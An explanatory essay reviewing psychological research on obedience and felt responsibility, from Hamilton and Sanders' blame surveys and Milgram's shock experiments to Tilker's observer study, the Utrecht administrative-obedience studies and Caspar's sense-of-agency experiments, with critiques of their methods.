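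In one story, a foreman at a fertiliser plant dumps waste into a river to save money, and people downstream fall ill. In others, a design engineer skimps on tests of a car and a laboratory technician skimps on tests of a drug, and the products injure customers. In another, a newspaper reporter suppresses information about a company's toxic waste, and birth defects later rise. Hamilton and Sanders randomly varied whether the employee acted on his own initiative, went along with colleagues or followed orders, and whether he was a subordinate or a more senior figure, such as the plant manager.

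The table shows the average responsibility that respondents assigned to the subordinate when he acted on his own and when he followed orders.

| Subordinate | Washington: alone / ordered | Moscow: alone / ordered | Tokyo: alone / ordered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory foreman | 91.7 / 73.2 | 87.9 / 63.6 | 84.7 / 58.4 |
| Car design engineer | 70.2 / 44.5 | 77.3 / 45.1 | 74.0 / 36.6 |
| Laboratory technician | 81.1 / 54.9 | 79.6 / 52.5 | 80.0 / 47.3 |
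| Newspaper reporter | 54.5 / 54.7 | 64.7 / 65.7 | 51.9 / 43.8 |

In the first three stories, orders reduced the subordinate's responsibility by between about a fifth and a half, and going along with colleagues reduced it by less. The Washington respondents, for example, rated the foreman's responsibility at 80.8 when he followed his colleagues and 73.2 when he followed orders.

In the same three stories, following instructions lowered senior employees' ratings by 3 to 18 points, compared with 19 to 37 points for subordinates. For example, the rating for the head of the Moscow drug project fell only from 86.3 to 83.1 when he did what his superiors wanted.

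Part of this difference may come from how Hamilton and Sanders wrote the stories. The plant manager's superior told him to save money, while the foreman's superior told him to dump the waste. The manager could have saved money in some harmless way, so respondents had good reason to excuse him less, whatever his rank. Hamilton and Sanders acknowledge this, but reply that instructions do become more general higher up an organisation. That makes the stories realistic, but the effect of rank cannot be separated from the effect of having more choice in this survey.

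The reporter is an exception, as orders hardly changed his rating in Washington or Moscow. Hamilton and Sanders suggest that people expect professionals to think for themselves, but orders lowered the rating of the design engineer, also a professional, by more than 25 points in all three cities. The reporter's case also differs because the newspaper did not produce the waste, and respondents may have seen its failure to report on the waste as a separate kind of wrong.

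Hamilton and Sanders had expected orders to excuse people more in Russia and Japan, which they considered more collectivist and hierarchical than the United States. The averages were in the expected direction, but the effect of orders did not differ by a statistically significant amount between countries in any of the stories.

These ratings help show how much an order protects someone from blame. A foreman who thinks others will judge him as the Washington respondents did will expect most of the blame for dumping the waste, even if his manager told him to do it. If he refuses and the waste goes to a proper site, there is no spill to blame him for. The prospect of blame therefore still gives him a reason to refuse, though a weaker one than if he expected all of it. The furniture buyer's position is different because her alternative, splitting the order, might also fail.

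By the same reasoning, middle managers should be less willing than their subordinates to carry out harmful instructions, because an order protects them less. The survey did not test this. Hamilton and Sanders also warn that attitudes toward obedience are not a simple predictor of who will obey.

### Answering for results or for methods

Independent people may choose commission jobs, but experiments avoid this problem because the researcher decides how each participant will be judged. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, and several colleagues have used experiments to compare process and outcome accountability.

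In *Accountability Systems and Group Norms*, Patil, Tetlock and Mellers (2017) asked participants to make predictions from several cues, each an imperfect guide to the right answer. Process accountability encouraged participants to stick too closely to the rules, and outcome accountability to depart from them too much.

The second result supports the claim that people held responsible for results are less inclined to do as they are told. It also shows that they can do worse by not following instructions, a possibility Van den Steen's model leaves open. In a prediction task, the researchers know how good the rules are, so they can tell when someone would have done better to follow them.

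Departing from a good rule can make results worse. Suppose a purchasing manual picks the better of two suppliers 70 per cent of the time. A buyer who always follows it will be right in 70 cases out of 100, but she will have 30 failures to explain. If the company judges her by results, she may start trying to spot the cases where the manual is wrong. If she departs from it in 30 of the 100 cases but cannot tell which ones it gets wrong, she will be right in 49 of the 70 cases where she follows it and 9 of the 30 where she doesn't, for a total of 58.

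If the market changes and the manual is right only 40 per cent of the time, the buyer who always follows it gets 40 of 100 cases right, while the one who departs from it in 30 cases gets 46. Patil (2014) argues more generally in her doctoral dissertation, *Systemic incongruity*, that a consistent bias toward or against conforming can be harmful, since employees who always conform fail to adapt to change.

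Over a longer period, judging people by results can work well. In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters in a ten-month tournament to be accountable for their accuracy, their methods, both, or neither. Forecasters accountable for accuracy predicted better than those accountable for methods, and their advantage grew over time. Those accountable for methods were better at sharing knowledge that helped other people.

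The forecasters had time to learn from their mistakes and had no manual prescribing their predictions, so independence was probably more useful to them than to Patil's participants. But neither experiment included a boss who ordered a particular answer and could punish refusal, so the experiments are better evidence of how people treat rules and methods than of how they treat commands.

### Answering to someone whose views are known

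When a boss has an opinion, people may also try to please whoever will judge them. Tetlock told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement. One reason is that people often cope with accountability by deferring to other people's judgement, which he and his colleagues call strategic attitude shifting.

Suppose the furniture buyer has to explain her choice of supplier to her manager, who has already said he prefers the new one. The easiest way to prepare is to choose the new supplier and repeat his own reasons. She can't do this if she has to explain her choice to a panel whose opinion she doesn't know. Some members may ask why she trusted an untested firm and others why she paid more for a familiar one, so she has to consider both objections before she chooses.

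Tetlock recommends telling people, before they decide, that they will answer to an audience they respect and whose views they don't know. They should also not feel they have to defend what they have already said or done. A buyer who learns only after placing an order that she must justify it to a panel will probably look for arguments in favour of it.

The audience's views can matter even if the company judges people only by how they reached their decisions. A manager who asks his buyer for a careful explanation may think he is encouraging independent judgement, but if she knows which answer he wants, he may just get a longer argument for it. She may still tell him he is wrong, but only if she wants to be right more than she wants his approval. It could therefore matter whether an inspector with the power to stop a production line explains her decisions to the plant manager, who plainly wants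 the line to keep running, or to someone outside the plant whose preference she can't guess.

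## Milgram's obedience experiments and versions that changed who was responsible

The study of accountants who padded their budgets did not show whether people obey because they feel less responsible. Several psychologists have tried to find out by changing how responsible people are before they decide whether to obey. They used versions of the procedure Stanley Milgram devised for his obedience experiments, which he ran at Yale University in 1961 and 1962. Milgram thought that people obeyed harmful orders because they stopped regarding themselves as responsible.

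### The procedure and its results

Each participant came to the laboratory for what he thought was a study of punishment and learning. There he met an actor posing as a second volunteer. A rigged draw made the participant the teacher and the actor the learner. The experimenter strapped electrodes to the learner in the next room and sat the teacher in front of a machine with 30 switches, marked from 15 to 450 volts. The teacher tested the learner on pairs of words and was told to give him a shock for every mistake, 15 volts stronger each time.

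The learner got no shocks, but his reactions were scripted. In the usual version, described by Gibson (2019) in *The Obedience Experiments*, he began to yelp at 75 volts, demanded to be released at 150, refused to answer after 300 and fell silent from 345 onwards. If the teacher hesitated, the experimenter urged him on with up to four set phrases, or prods, from "Please continue" to "You have no other choice, you must go on." The experimenter stopped the session only if the teacher defied the fourth prod. Milgram counted a teacher as obedient if he went all the way to 450 volts.

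In the best-known version, where the learner also complained about his heart, 26 of 40 teachers (65 per cent) went to the end. Results varied widely across the 23 versions. *Meta-Milgram* (Nick Haslam, Steve Loughnan and Gina Perry, 2014) combined 21 of them and found that 43.6 per cent of the 740 participants went to the end. The table gives some of its figures.

| What Milgram arranged | Reached 450 volts |
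|---|---|
| Learner in another room, no cries | 26 of 40 |
| Learner in another room, cries and protests | 25 of 40 |
| Learner in the same room | 16 of 40 |
| Teacher had to hold the learner's hand on a shock plate | 12 of 40 |
| Learner was the teacher's friend or relative | 3 of 20 |
| Experimenter left the room | 9 of 40 |
| Two fellow teachers refused to go on | 4 of 40 |
| Participant read out the words while someone else gave the shocks | 37 of 40 |
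| Teacher chose the strength of the shocks himself | 1 of 40 |

In the last row, where teachers chose the shock level themselves, 95 per cent stayed below 150 volts throughout, which shows that hardly anyone wanted to give strong shocks. The teachers who went to 450 volts on instructions were therefore obeying in the strict sense, because almost none of them would have gone that high without the instructions.

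### The agentic state

According to Milgram, people usually act autonomously and regard what they do as their own. Under an authority they accept, however, they may enter an agentic state, in which they see themselves as carrying out someone else's wishes. In a passage reprinted in *Between conscience and obedience* (2021), Milgram called this change of viewpoint the essence of obedience. He thought everything else about obedience followed from it.

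People in this state still feel some responsibility. *The Milgram Paradigm After 35 Years* (Blass, 1999) quotes Milgram as saying that a man "feels responsible to the authority directing him" but not for the content of what the authority prescribes. A teacher in this state might worry about reading the words clearly and pressing the right switch, but see the learner's pain as the experimenter's responsibility. The procedure encouraged this view. If a teacher asked who was responsible for any harm to the learner, the experimenter said that he himself was.

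The agentic state is about how responsible a person feels for an outcome, whereas Van den Steen's model is about the person's stake in it. A teacher who believes the experimenter is entirely responsible for the shocks may still hate to hear the learner scream, and so have a stake in the outcome without feeling responsible for it. Many of Milgram's teachers were clearly distressed, including many who continued.

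Milgram also asked participants afterwards to divide responsibility for the learner's suffering between the experimenter, themselves and the learner. *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* (Grzyb and Dolinski, 2025) reports that those who had defied the experimenter considered themselves mainly responsible, while those who had obeyed to the end gave the experimenter only slightly more responsibility than they gave themselves. If the obedient participants had seen themselves as mere instruments, one would expect them to have given the experimenter most of it.

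Grzyb and Dolinski defend Milgram by arguing that people who have just shocked a man to the end of the scale may blame themselves in a way they did not while pressing the switches. That is possible, but then their later answers cannot support his theory either. Later researchers tried to measure felt responsibility closer to the ordered act.

In *Shock Treatment*, Alexander Haslam, Stephen Reicher and Kathryn Millard (2015) object that obedience, which ranged from 0 to 100 per cent across Milgram's versions, did not match how far each version encouraged people to hand responsibility to the experimenter. For example, when two fellow teachers refused to continue, only 4 of 40 participants went to the end, although the experimenter was as much in charge as before. Even if giving up responsibility makes people more obedient, something else must explain much of this variation.

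### Helping someone else give the shocks

The highest rate in the table comes from a version in which the participant assisted by reading out the word pairs while another supposed volunteer pressed the switches. The learner was in the next room and protested as usual, but 37 of 40 participants stayed to the end, compared with 25 of 40 when participants pressed the switches themselves.

Physical distance cannot explain the difference, since the learner was just as far away. Nick Haslam and colleagues estimated the effects of distance and indirectness separately, controlling for the other features Milgram varied. Having someone else give the shocks multiplied the odds of continuing to the end by about nine. The odds fell when the learner was closer or was someone the participant already knew.

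The assistant also worked alongside another volunteer, who may have made it seem normal to continue by pressing switch after switch. In a version where the participant gave the shocks himself while two fellow teachers urged him to obey, 29 of 40 participants obeyed. This suggests that the other volunteer's presence was only part of the reason almost all the assistants stayed.

But the assistant's role differs from the teacher's in several ways at once. He probably feels less responsible, can expect others to blame him less, and doesn't have to press the switch himself, which is unpleasant. He may also think that leaving wouldn't help the learner, because the other volunteer could read the words too. A person may refuse to do something with his own hands even when he would be no more responsible for the result than an assistant. This version therefore shows only that people comply more when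 they take part indirectly, not why they do.

In another of Milgram's versions, most of the people who refused to give stronger shocks failed to stop someone else from giving them. The experimenter left the room, and another actor, posing as an ordinary volunteer, ordered stronger shocks on his own initiative. Sixteen of 20 participants refused. The actor then took over the switches. Nobody had told the participants that it was their job to protect the learner, and in 11 of those 16 sessions the actor reached 450 volts. Most of the participants who failed to stop him objected, but only five prevented him from finishing, for instance by unplugging the generator or holding him back.

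### An observer responsible for the learner

In his 1967 doctoral thesis, the psychologist Harvey Tilker gave some participants that job. He published the study in 1970 under the same title, *Socially Responsible Behavior as a Function of Observer Responsibility and Victim Feedback*. His participants were 45 male first-year students at Michigan State University. Each came to the laboratory with two actors, and a rigged draw made the actors the teacher and the learner and the student the observer. The observer sat beside the teacher and wrote down the learner's answers and the voltage of each shock.

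Before leaving for his office next door, the experimenter gave each pair of observer and teacher one of three instructions. He told some pairs that the teacher was completely responsible for the study and for the learner's well-being, and would have the final say on procedure. He told others to settle such matters between themselves. He told the rest that the observer had both the responsibility and the final say.

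Tilker also varied what the observer knew about the learner. Some observers saw only his answers light up on a box, some also heard his protests, and some heard him and watched him through a one-way mirror as he struggled to get free. If the observer objected, the teacher worked through ten prepared replies, which began politely and ended with "Shut up." The shocks continued to 375 volts unless the observer called the experimenter, switched off the machine, restrained the teacher or left.

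There were five observers in each of the nine combinations. The table shows how many of each five stopped the experiment.

| What the observer could see and hear | Teacher responsible | Responsibility unclear | Observer responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the learner's answers | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| The learner's protests | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| The learner's protests and struggles | 1 | 2 | 5 |

All five observers who were responsible and could see and hear the learner stopped the shocks, at about 250 volts on average. The learner had first asked to be freed at 225 volts. Only one of five observers intervened in the group that saw and heard the same things but had been told that the teacher was responsible. This comparison separates responsibility from closeness to the victim better than anything in Milgram's own series. Fear of sanctions does not explain the difference either, since the experimenter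 had paid the observers in advance and did not threaten to punish them if the learner came to harm.

The middle row, however, doesn't fit the claim well. Of the observers who could only hear the learner, three of five intervened when the teacher was responsible, and one of five did when the observers themselves were responsible. Perhaps responsibility has little effect until people are certain that someone is being hurt. With five people in each group, a couple of unusually bold or timid students could also have produced this result.

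The students' explanations fit the idea that the instructions mattered. Most of those who did nothing when the teacher was responsible said they had expected him to do something about the learner's condition. Those who intervened when they were responsible reminded the experimenter that he had told them they were. Many were also afraid. One said he had wondered what would happen to him if the others were crazy enough to hurt the learner.

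Tilker's instruction made the observer responsible for the learner and also gave him authority over the procedure. An observer who stopped the shocks was defying the teacher, but he was not disobeying the experimenter, who had left the decision to him. The study therefore applies more to an inspector who may halt a production line than to an employee who refuses an order. To separate the effects of responsibility and authority, Tilker would have needed one group of observers who were responsible for the learner but had no final say, and another group who had the final say but were not responsible for him.

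### Legal liability in the Utrecht studies

In *Administrative Obedience* (1986), Wim Meeus and Quinten Raaijmakers of Utrecht University in the Netherlands introduced a procedure that replaced the electric shocks with harm closer to the kind people do in offices. A job applicant came to the laboratory to take a test that would decide whether he was hired. The experimenter ordered the participant, as part of a research project, to disturb the applicant during the test and make him nervous. The applicant failed and remained unemployed.

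More than 90 per cent of participants carried out these orders, although they thought them unfair and did not enjoy the task. This rate was higher than in Milgram's comparable version. When the experimenter was absent or two fellow participants rebelled, obedience fell by about as much as it had in Milgram's laboratory.

The obedience rate depends heavily on the details of the situation. Bocchiaro and Zimbardo (2010), in *Defying Unjust Authority*, modelled their experiment on the Utrecht studies. They ordered participants to make up to 15 increasingly hostile comments to another person whenever he failed a trial, and only 30 per cent obeyed to the end. Isolating the effect of responsibility therefore requires comparing people who follow the same procedure in the same laboratory.

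In a later Utrecht experiment, the researchers made participants legally liable for any harm the applicant suffered, and obedience fell sharply. In the ordinary version, the order gave participants considerable protection from blame, since they could say that they had only done what the research project required. Liability removed much of this protection. It also gave them a stake in the outcome, which was a reason to refuse because obeying would make the applicant lose his job.

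The result fits Van den Steen's model well. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a participant would pay £60 to avoid harming the applicant and £100 to avoid refusing the experimenter, so he obeys. If he then learns that he has a 1 in 20 chance of having to pay the applicant £5,000, obeying costs him another £250 on average, and he refuses, even if he feels no more responsible for the applicant than before.

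The liability experiment therefore cannot distinguish the effect of responsibility from the effect of fearing sanctions. Accepting liability may well have made participants think harder about what they were doing, or see the applicant's failure as their own work, but the risk of a claim would have been enough to deter many of them. An experimenter could test this by telling one group that they were responsible for the harm while promising to pay any claims against them. If these participants also refused, fear of paying could not explain their refusal.

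Even so, the result is just as useful to anyone who assigns jobs, because an organisation can make its staff liable for harm much more easily than it can make them feel responsible. The Utrecht participants behaved as the claim predicts.

### Voicing responsibility and voicing concern

In a 2009 study, Jerry Burger of Santa Clara University repeated Milgram's procedure without putting people through all of it. He stopped each session just after 150 volts, where the learner first demanded to be let out, because 79 per cent of those who continued past that point in Milgram's experiments had gone on to 450. Of Burger's participants, 70 per cent were ready to continue past 150 volts, compared with 82.5 per cent in Milgram's version.

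Burger, Girgis and Manning later examined what participants had said during the sessions and in conversations afterwards. Jarrett (2011) reports in *Rethinking Milgram's obedience studies* that those who expressed a sense of responsibility for their actions were the least likely to go past 150 volts. Participants who voiced more concern for the learner needed more prods but were just as likely to press the switch in the end.

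Participants who voiced concern for the learner did not stop more often. This counts against the obvious alternative explanation for refusal, that responsible people stopped only because they cared more about him. No one in the study threatened participants with a penalty for harming him, either.

This evidence is still a correlation, and it has the same weakness as the accountants' ratings, which is that the decision may have come before the feeling of responsibility. Someone who has decided to stop may say "I can't be responsible for this" to give the experimenter a reason, and someone who has already stopped can comfortably take responsibility for what he did. The experimenter also told participants who asked about responsibility that it was his, so some who had started to feel responsible may have stopped saying so.

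How much people say can also be a poor guide to how concerned they are. A person may be too appalled to say much, or may talk at length about the learner's pain instead of doing anything about it. Tilker's observers often protested for some time before they acted, and he thought protesting gave them a chance to judge how risky it would be to intervene.

### Teaching the learner first

Grzyb and Dolinski noticed that Milgram's "teachers" acted as examiners, since they tested a learner and punished his mistakes but never taught anyone. A schoolteacher gets some of the credit when a pupil does well, because she prepared him, and some of the blame when he does badly, because she may have explained things poorly or failed to make him study. An examiner gets neither credit nor blame for how the pupil does. Grzyb and Dolinski suspected that the examiner's role made Milgram's participants more obedient,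 because they could regard the learner's mistakes as entirely his own.

Eighty people in Poland, half of them women, took part in a study that used Burger's shortened procedure with ten switches. In the examiner group, the learner, an actor, memorised eight pairs of syllables on his own. In the teacher group, the participant spent about eight minutes teaching him the same pairs, until he could repeat them quickly and without errors. During the test, the learner made the same mistakes and uttered the same cries in both groups.

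Of the 40 examiners, 36 (90 per cent) pressed all ten switches, compared with 31 of the 40 teachers (77.5 per cent). More than twice as many teachers as examiners refused, but a difference of this size could easily arise by chance (p = 0.13), and a further statistical test favoured no difference by about seven to one. The experiment was also small. If the true rates of refusal were 10 and 22.5 per cent, an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference would require about 135 people in each group.

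Teachers needed significantly more prods than examiners (median 0.5 versus zero, p = 0.025). Grzyb and Dolinski think this was a sign of disobedience that had no time to develop in their short procedure. They cite an analysis of Milgram's sessions, which found that most people who eventually stopped had needed prodding earlier. But Burger's concerned participants also needed more prods and were no more likely to stop by 150 volts. The number of prods probably reflects how uneasy people are, and only some uneasy people refuse to continue.

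The experimenters told participants at least three times that they could leave and keep the money. Since this applied equally to both groups, fear of sanctions cannot explain why the teachers were more reluctant. Closeness to the learner might explain it, because the teachers had worked with him for eight minutes and watched him improve, so they may have liked him more. Grzyb and Dolinski reply that in earlier experiments participants filled in questionnaires alongside the learner, and sometimes chatted with him, without becoming less obedient. But these activities are different from helping him succeed. Grzyb and Dolinski suggest adding a group who first solve a crossword puzzle with the learner, which would show whether any shared task has the same effect. They did not ask participants how responsible they felt.

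Responsibility for the learner's answers would not necessarily make someone less willing to punish him, either. The experimenter said that the study was about how punishment affects learning. A teacher who wanted credit for good answers, and believed that shocks would produce them, would have had more reason to press the switches. In Van den Steen's model, a larger stake in the outcome makes people more obedient when they think the order will work. Grzyb and Dolinski's account depends instead on the teacher thinking it unfair to hurt the learner for a failure that is partly her own.

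### Commitment to the experiment

Some psychologists think that Milgram's participants had not given up responsibility. According to Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher's theory of engaged followership, people keep giving shocks because they identify with the experimenter and believe in his scientific work, and they refuse if they identify more with the learner. In this view, obedience is a kind of cooperation, so a committed participant might feel fully responsible for the shocks.

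The experimenter's four prods provide some of the best evidence against the idea that people obeyed because they were in an agentic state. The first three prods are requests or appeals to the needs of the experiment, and they often worked. The fourth is the only plain order, and people who heard it nearly always refused to continue. If people were in an agentic state, we would expect a clear order to be the most effective. Haslam and Reicher argue that a request treats the participant as a partner, while an order sets the experimenter against him.

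Alexander Haslam and colleagues restaged five of Milgram's versions with 14 professional actors. Each actor developed a character, and knew only that the character had volunteered for a psychology experiment. Ten of them received the experimenter's fourth prod, and nine of those stopped at once. The more a character identified with the experimenter relative to the learner, the stronger the shocks the character gave (the correlation was 0.56). However, only identification with the learner significantly predicted the shocks by itself, so the result may mainly reflect sympathy for the learner.

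Critics argue instead that the fourth prod, the order, worked worst because experimenters used it only on people who had resisted the other three and so were the most determined to stop. Supporters answer that the order still worked worst when researchers gave different people different prods. Grzyb and Dolinski add that the fourth prod contradicted an assurance that participants could leave whenever they liked, and that even a polite request from someone in charge can sound like a command.

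They also point out that participants committed to science should not have needed so many prods from the experimenter, and that a recent study found people just as obedient when they thought they were taking part in a commercial marketing test. Experts judging Milgram's best-known version from a description expected participants to identify more with the learner than with the experimenter. If they were right, the theory would predict widespread refusal, but most participants obeyed.

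Outsiders do not find identification a natural explanation either. Blass showed 35 students part of Milgram's film, in which a man keeps giving shocks, and asked them to rank six possible reasons. They ranked the experimenter's expertise first, his right to give instructions a close second, and fear of what would happen if the man stopped third. Admiration for the experimenter came last by a wide margin. The belief that the study was valuable, which is closer to what Haslam and Reicher mean by identification, came fourth.

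If engaged followership is right about some people, making them responsible for results could make them more willing to continue, whereas Milgram would expect it to make them less willing. A participant who believes in the experiment and feels responsible for its success has a reason to finish it. Responsibility would lead him to stop only if he felt responsible for the learner.

### Reluctance to confront the experimenter

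A simpler explanation is that people could not bring themselves to defy the experimenter to his face. Milgram himself wrote that participants dreaded seeming arrogant and rude if they broke off. Grzyb and Dolinski cite an analysis that sorted his versions by whether stopping required a direct clash with the experimenter. On average, 54.61 per cent of participants obeyed in the versions that required a clash, compared with 11.25 per cent in the others.

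In Van den Steen's terms, this awkwardness is a penalty for disobedience. It is immediate and certain, and the participant bears it himself, though it may seem trivial beside a man's screams. If he also thinks the experimenter will be held responsible for what happens to the learner, even a small penalty may be enough to keep him pressing the switches. The two explanations can therefore both be true.

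Reluctance to make a scene cannot explain all the results, because obedience also varied while the experimenter stayed in the room. It fell from 26 of 40 participants to 12 of 40 as Milgram brought the learner closer, though refusing was presumably just as embarrassing. Nick Haslam and colleagues found that features of the situation related to the experimenter predicted obedience about as well as those related to the learner, and concluded that an explanation which ignores either must be incomplete. Some of the versions without a clash also changed other things. For example, participants who chose the shocks themselves had no orders to follow, as well as nobody to defy.

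Grzyb and Dolinski think that participants are torn between not wanting to hurt the learner and not wanting to disappoint the experimenter. On this view, teaching the learner first makes hurting him feel worse but doesn't change how embarrassing it is to refuse.

### Doubts that the shocks were real

The last objection is that many participants may not have believed they were hurting anyone. According to the Donders Institute's *How far does our obedience go?*, most of those who thought the learner was receiving shocks did not obey. If so, the high rates of obedience come largely from people who saw through the deception, and are weak evidence of how people respond to orders to do harm.

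Hollander and Turowetz (2017), in *Normalizing trust*, studied recordings of 91 interviews conducted immediately after Milgram's sessions. Jarrett gives the main figures in *New analysis suggests most Milgram participants realised the "obedience experiments" were not really dangerous* (2017). Of the 46 obedient participants, 72 per cent said at least once that the learner had not really been harmed. Just under 60 per cent said they had been following instructions, which gives Milgram's theory some support. Fewer than 25 per cent mentioned the importance of the experiment, and only six of the 91 interviewees used the word "science" or "scientific," which is hard to reconcile with engaged followership.

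People again gave these explanations after the event, when they had good reason to report beliefs that justified what they had done. Someone who had gone up to 450 volts could do this by saying he never thought the shocks were dangerous, and someone who had refused by saying he did. This could produce a link between belief and refusal even if both had believed the same thing during the session.

In their debriefing, Grzyb and Dolinski found that none of their 80 participants had doubted the shocks. Sixty-seven had still pressed all ten switches, but the session ended there, at 150 volts, so nobody had to decide whether to give the strongest shocks on the machine. The participants' distress is weaker evidence that they believed in the shocks, because people can evidently be upset by suffering that they know is artificial. Uzelac and Yang, in *Obedience to Authority*, describe an experiment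 in which the learner was a computer-generated figure. Participants who could see and hear her were more upset and less compliant than those who received only text.

Some participants who said that the learner was unharmed did not mean that the shocks were fake. One obedient participant told the interviewer, "If it was that serious you woulda stopped me." He may have believed that every shock was real, but he had left it to the experimenter to decide when they became dangerous.

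## Real shocks and a coffee grinder: whether orders reduce felt responsibility

Many of Milgram's obedient participants said afterwards that the learner had come to no real harm. The psychologist Emilie Caspar avoids this problem by using real shocks, usually ones that participants have felt themselves. Her experiments support one part of Milgram's theory, that people feel less responsible when they act on orders. But in a German experiment, people who obeyed an order to shred live beetles considered themselves almost fully responsible.

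Even if orders make people feel less responsible, this may not be why they obey. A clerk might feel less responsible for the letters her boss tells her to send, but send them only because she wants to keep her job. People might also act differently when told a decision is theirs, without feeling any more responsible for it. Caspar's early work mainly concerns how orders affect the feeling of responsibility, while the German experiment mainly tested what happens when people are told they may decide.

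### Timing a button press

In *Coercion Changes the Sense of Agency in the Human Brain*, Caspar, Christensen and colleagues (2016) recruited pairs of female students who did not know each other. One was the agent and the other the "victim." They sat facing each other and swapped roles halfway through. In 60 trials, the experimenter looked away while the agent chose freely between two keys, one of which gave the victim a painful shock and earned the agent 5p. In another 60, the experimenter stood beside the agent, watched her, and told her each time which key to press. In a second group, the agent took 5p from the victim instead of shocking her.

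Caspar and her colleagues wanted to measure the agent's sense of agency, which is the feeling of controlling one's actions and, through them, events in the outside world. People who have just hurt someone may have reasons to understate this feeling, so the researchers measured it indirectly. Each key press produced a tone 200, 500 or 800 milliseconds later, and the agent estimated the delay.

People usually judge such a delay to be shorter when they move voluntarily than when something else moves their finger, such as a magnetic pulse to the part of the brain that controls movement. Researchers therefore take a longer estimate as a sign of a weaker sense of agency.

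On average, agents estimated the delay at 370 milliseconds when they chose freely and 437 when they followed orders. Their estimates under orders did not differ significantly from those they gave when the experimenter pushed their finger down on the key. Orders had much the same effect whether or not the key press harmed anyone.

In a second experiment with 20 women, the researchers found a similar difference in the estimates. They also recorded electrical activity from the scalp, which showed that the brain's early response to the tone was about a quarter smaller under orders. In a questionnaire at the end, the women rated their responsibility at 87 per cent when they chose freely, 35 per cent when they followed orders and 18 per cent when the experimenter pressed their finger down, so they did not regard an ordered action as something that merely happened to them.

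This is good evidence that people feel less responsible for what someone has told them to do than for what they have chosen. But the cause may be the lack of choice rather than authority. Caspar and colleagues cite an earlier finding that people's sense of agency weakens when they have fewer actions to choose from, so a coin toss that decided which key to press might have much the same effect as an order.

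The study is less informative about obedience. In the first experiment, agents in the shock group chose to give an average of about 31 shocks in 60 trials when they were free to decide, and the experimenter ordered 30, so the orders hardly changed the number. In the second, agents chose to give only about 19, so the orders made them give more shocks than they otherwise would have. But the researchers did not test whether the agents complied because they felt less responsible.

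### Commanders and intermediaries

Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard (2018) tested whether responsibility passes to the person giving the orders. In *Only giving orders?*, they added a third participant, the commander, who decided whether the agent should shock the victim. Everyone played each role in turn. Participants rated their responsibility at 89 per cent when they chose freely as agents, 41 per cent when they followed orders as agents and 81.5 per cent when they were commanders.

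By this measure the commander takes on most of the responsibility that the agent gives up, but the estimated delays don't show the same shift. Agents again gave longer estimates under orders (487 milliseconds, compared with 437), while commanders gave almost the same estimate when they issued the orders (477) as when they only watched the agent choose (475). Judging by these estimates, neither person had much sense of agency over an ordered shock.

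*Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary* (Caspar, Ioumpa and colleagues, 2022) compared commanders with people who only passed on the experimenter's orders. In both experiments, participants rated their responsibility at about 56 per cent when they relayed an order. When they decided for themselves what to tell a human agent, they rated it at 81 per cent in one experiment and 76 per cent in the other. Participants in the second experiment also estimated delays. Their estimates did not differ between the two roles, but only 28 of the 48 participants gave usable ones.

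The two measures do not always agree, so it is risky to treat the estimated delay as a more accurate version of the questionnaire. They even moved in opposite directions in one study. *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions* (2025) found a stronger sense of agency by an indirect measure in morally difficult situations, but lower rated responsibility when people interacted with either of two AI systems. A commander may well know that she is responsible for a shock without the feeling that usually comes with moving her own finger. Her beliefs about what she is responsible for may predict whether she will refuse the next order better than that feeling does.

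Participants in the 2022 experiments sometimes gave their orders to a simple robot instead of a person. In one experiment they felt more responsible when the robot carried out their decision (86 per cent) than when a person did (76 per cent). The other experiment did not show a clear difference. If the effect is real, it may occur because a robot cannot share the responsibility.

### Objections to the method

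The psychologist Clark McCauley questioned these experiments in *The Psychology of a New Obedience Paradigm*, a Lawfare review of Caspar's 2024 book *Just Following Orders*. He suggested that the participants in the original study, all women, may have obeyed partly to help a young female experimenter get the results she wanted. The same wish to help could have affected their questionnaire answers, because they rated both conditions together and could easily guess that they were supposed to feel less responsible under orders.

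The same wish explains the estimated delays less convincingly, because participants would have had to know that a longer estimate meant a weaker sense of agency. But the experimenter stood over the agent in one condition and looked away in the other. Being watched may make people nervous or distract them, and either could affect how they judge time. The 2018 experiment has a similar weakness, because the commander stood up to give orders and sat down to watch. It does rule out tiredness as an explanation, because the researchers varied which condition came first. In the first experiment of 2016, everyone chose freely before taking orders, so tiredness could have lengthened the later estimates.

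McCauley also objected to the swapping of roles. Someone who has just received shocks may feel entitled to give some back, and in the first experiment women who had received more shocks as victims chose to give more as agents. This makes the number of freely chosen shocks hard to interpret. It also makes the situation unlike most cases in which people harm others on orders. It is less clear why swapping roles would make people feel less responsible under orders than when they chose freely. In the 2022 experiments, whether people played agent or victim first had no clear effect on their ratings.

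His most important objection is that Caspar did not measure how responsible the experimenter seemed, so an agent's low rating of her own responsibility does not show that she has transferred it to anyone. The 2018 study partly addresses this, since the people who gave the orders rated themselves as highly responsible. But the agents did not report how responsible they thought the commander was, which is what Milgram's theory is about.

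McCauley also questioned the brain recordings. He pointed out that choosing and following orders are different situations, so we should expect some difference in brain activity. A smaller response to the tone is consistent with a weaker sense of agency, but it could also mean that the agent was paying more attention to the experimenter.

### Whether people who feel responsible refuse more often

To find out whether feeling less responsible leads people to obey, researchers need some participants who refuse. *A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority* (Caspar, 2021) reports that only 27 of about 800 earlier volunteers had disobeyed Caspar, six of them for reasons other than sparing the victim.

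She therefore redesigned the procedure. The experimenter gave orders through headphones from another room, and 64 of the 96 orders were to give a shock. Of the 180 volunteers, 120 also did a set of trials in which they could choose freely. They gave shocks in 32 per cent of the free trials and 68 per cent of the trials with orders, so much of what they did under orders was obedience in the strict sense.

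Volunteers who felt more responsible refused more often, but the correlation was modest (0.30), so felt responsibility would account for only about 9 per cent of the variation in refusals. The volunteers rated their responsibility afterwards, so, as with the accountants who padded their budgets, refusing may have made them feel responsible rather than the other way round.

Two changes that Caspar made herself had clearer effects. Volunteers refused 20 per cent of the orders to shock when she explained that she needed recordings of their muscle activity, and 43 per cent when she gave no reason. They refused 25 per cent when they earned five cents per shock, and 45 per cent when they earned nothing. In Van den Steen's terms, losing five cents is a very small penalty for disobedience, but it reduced refusals considerably.

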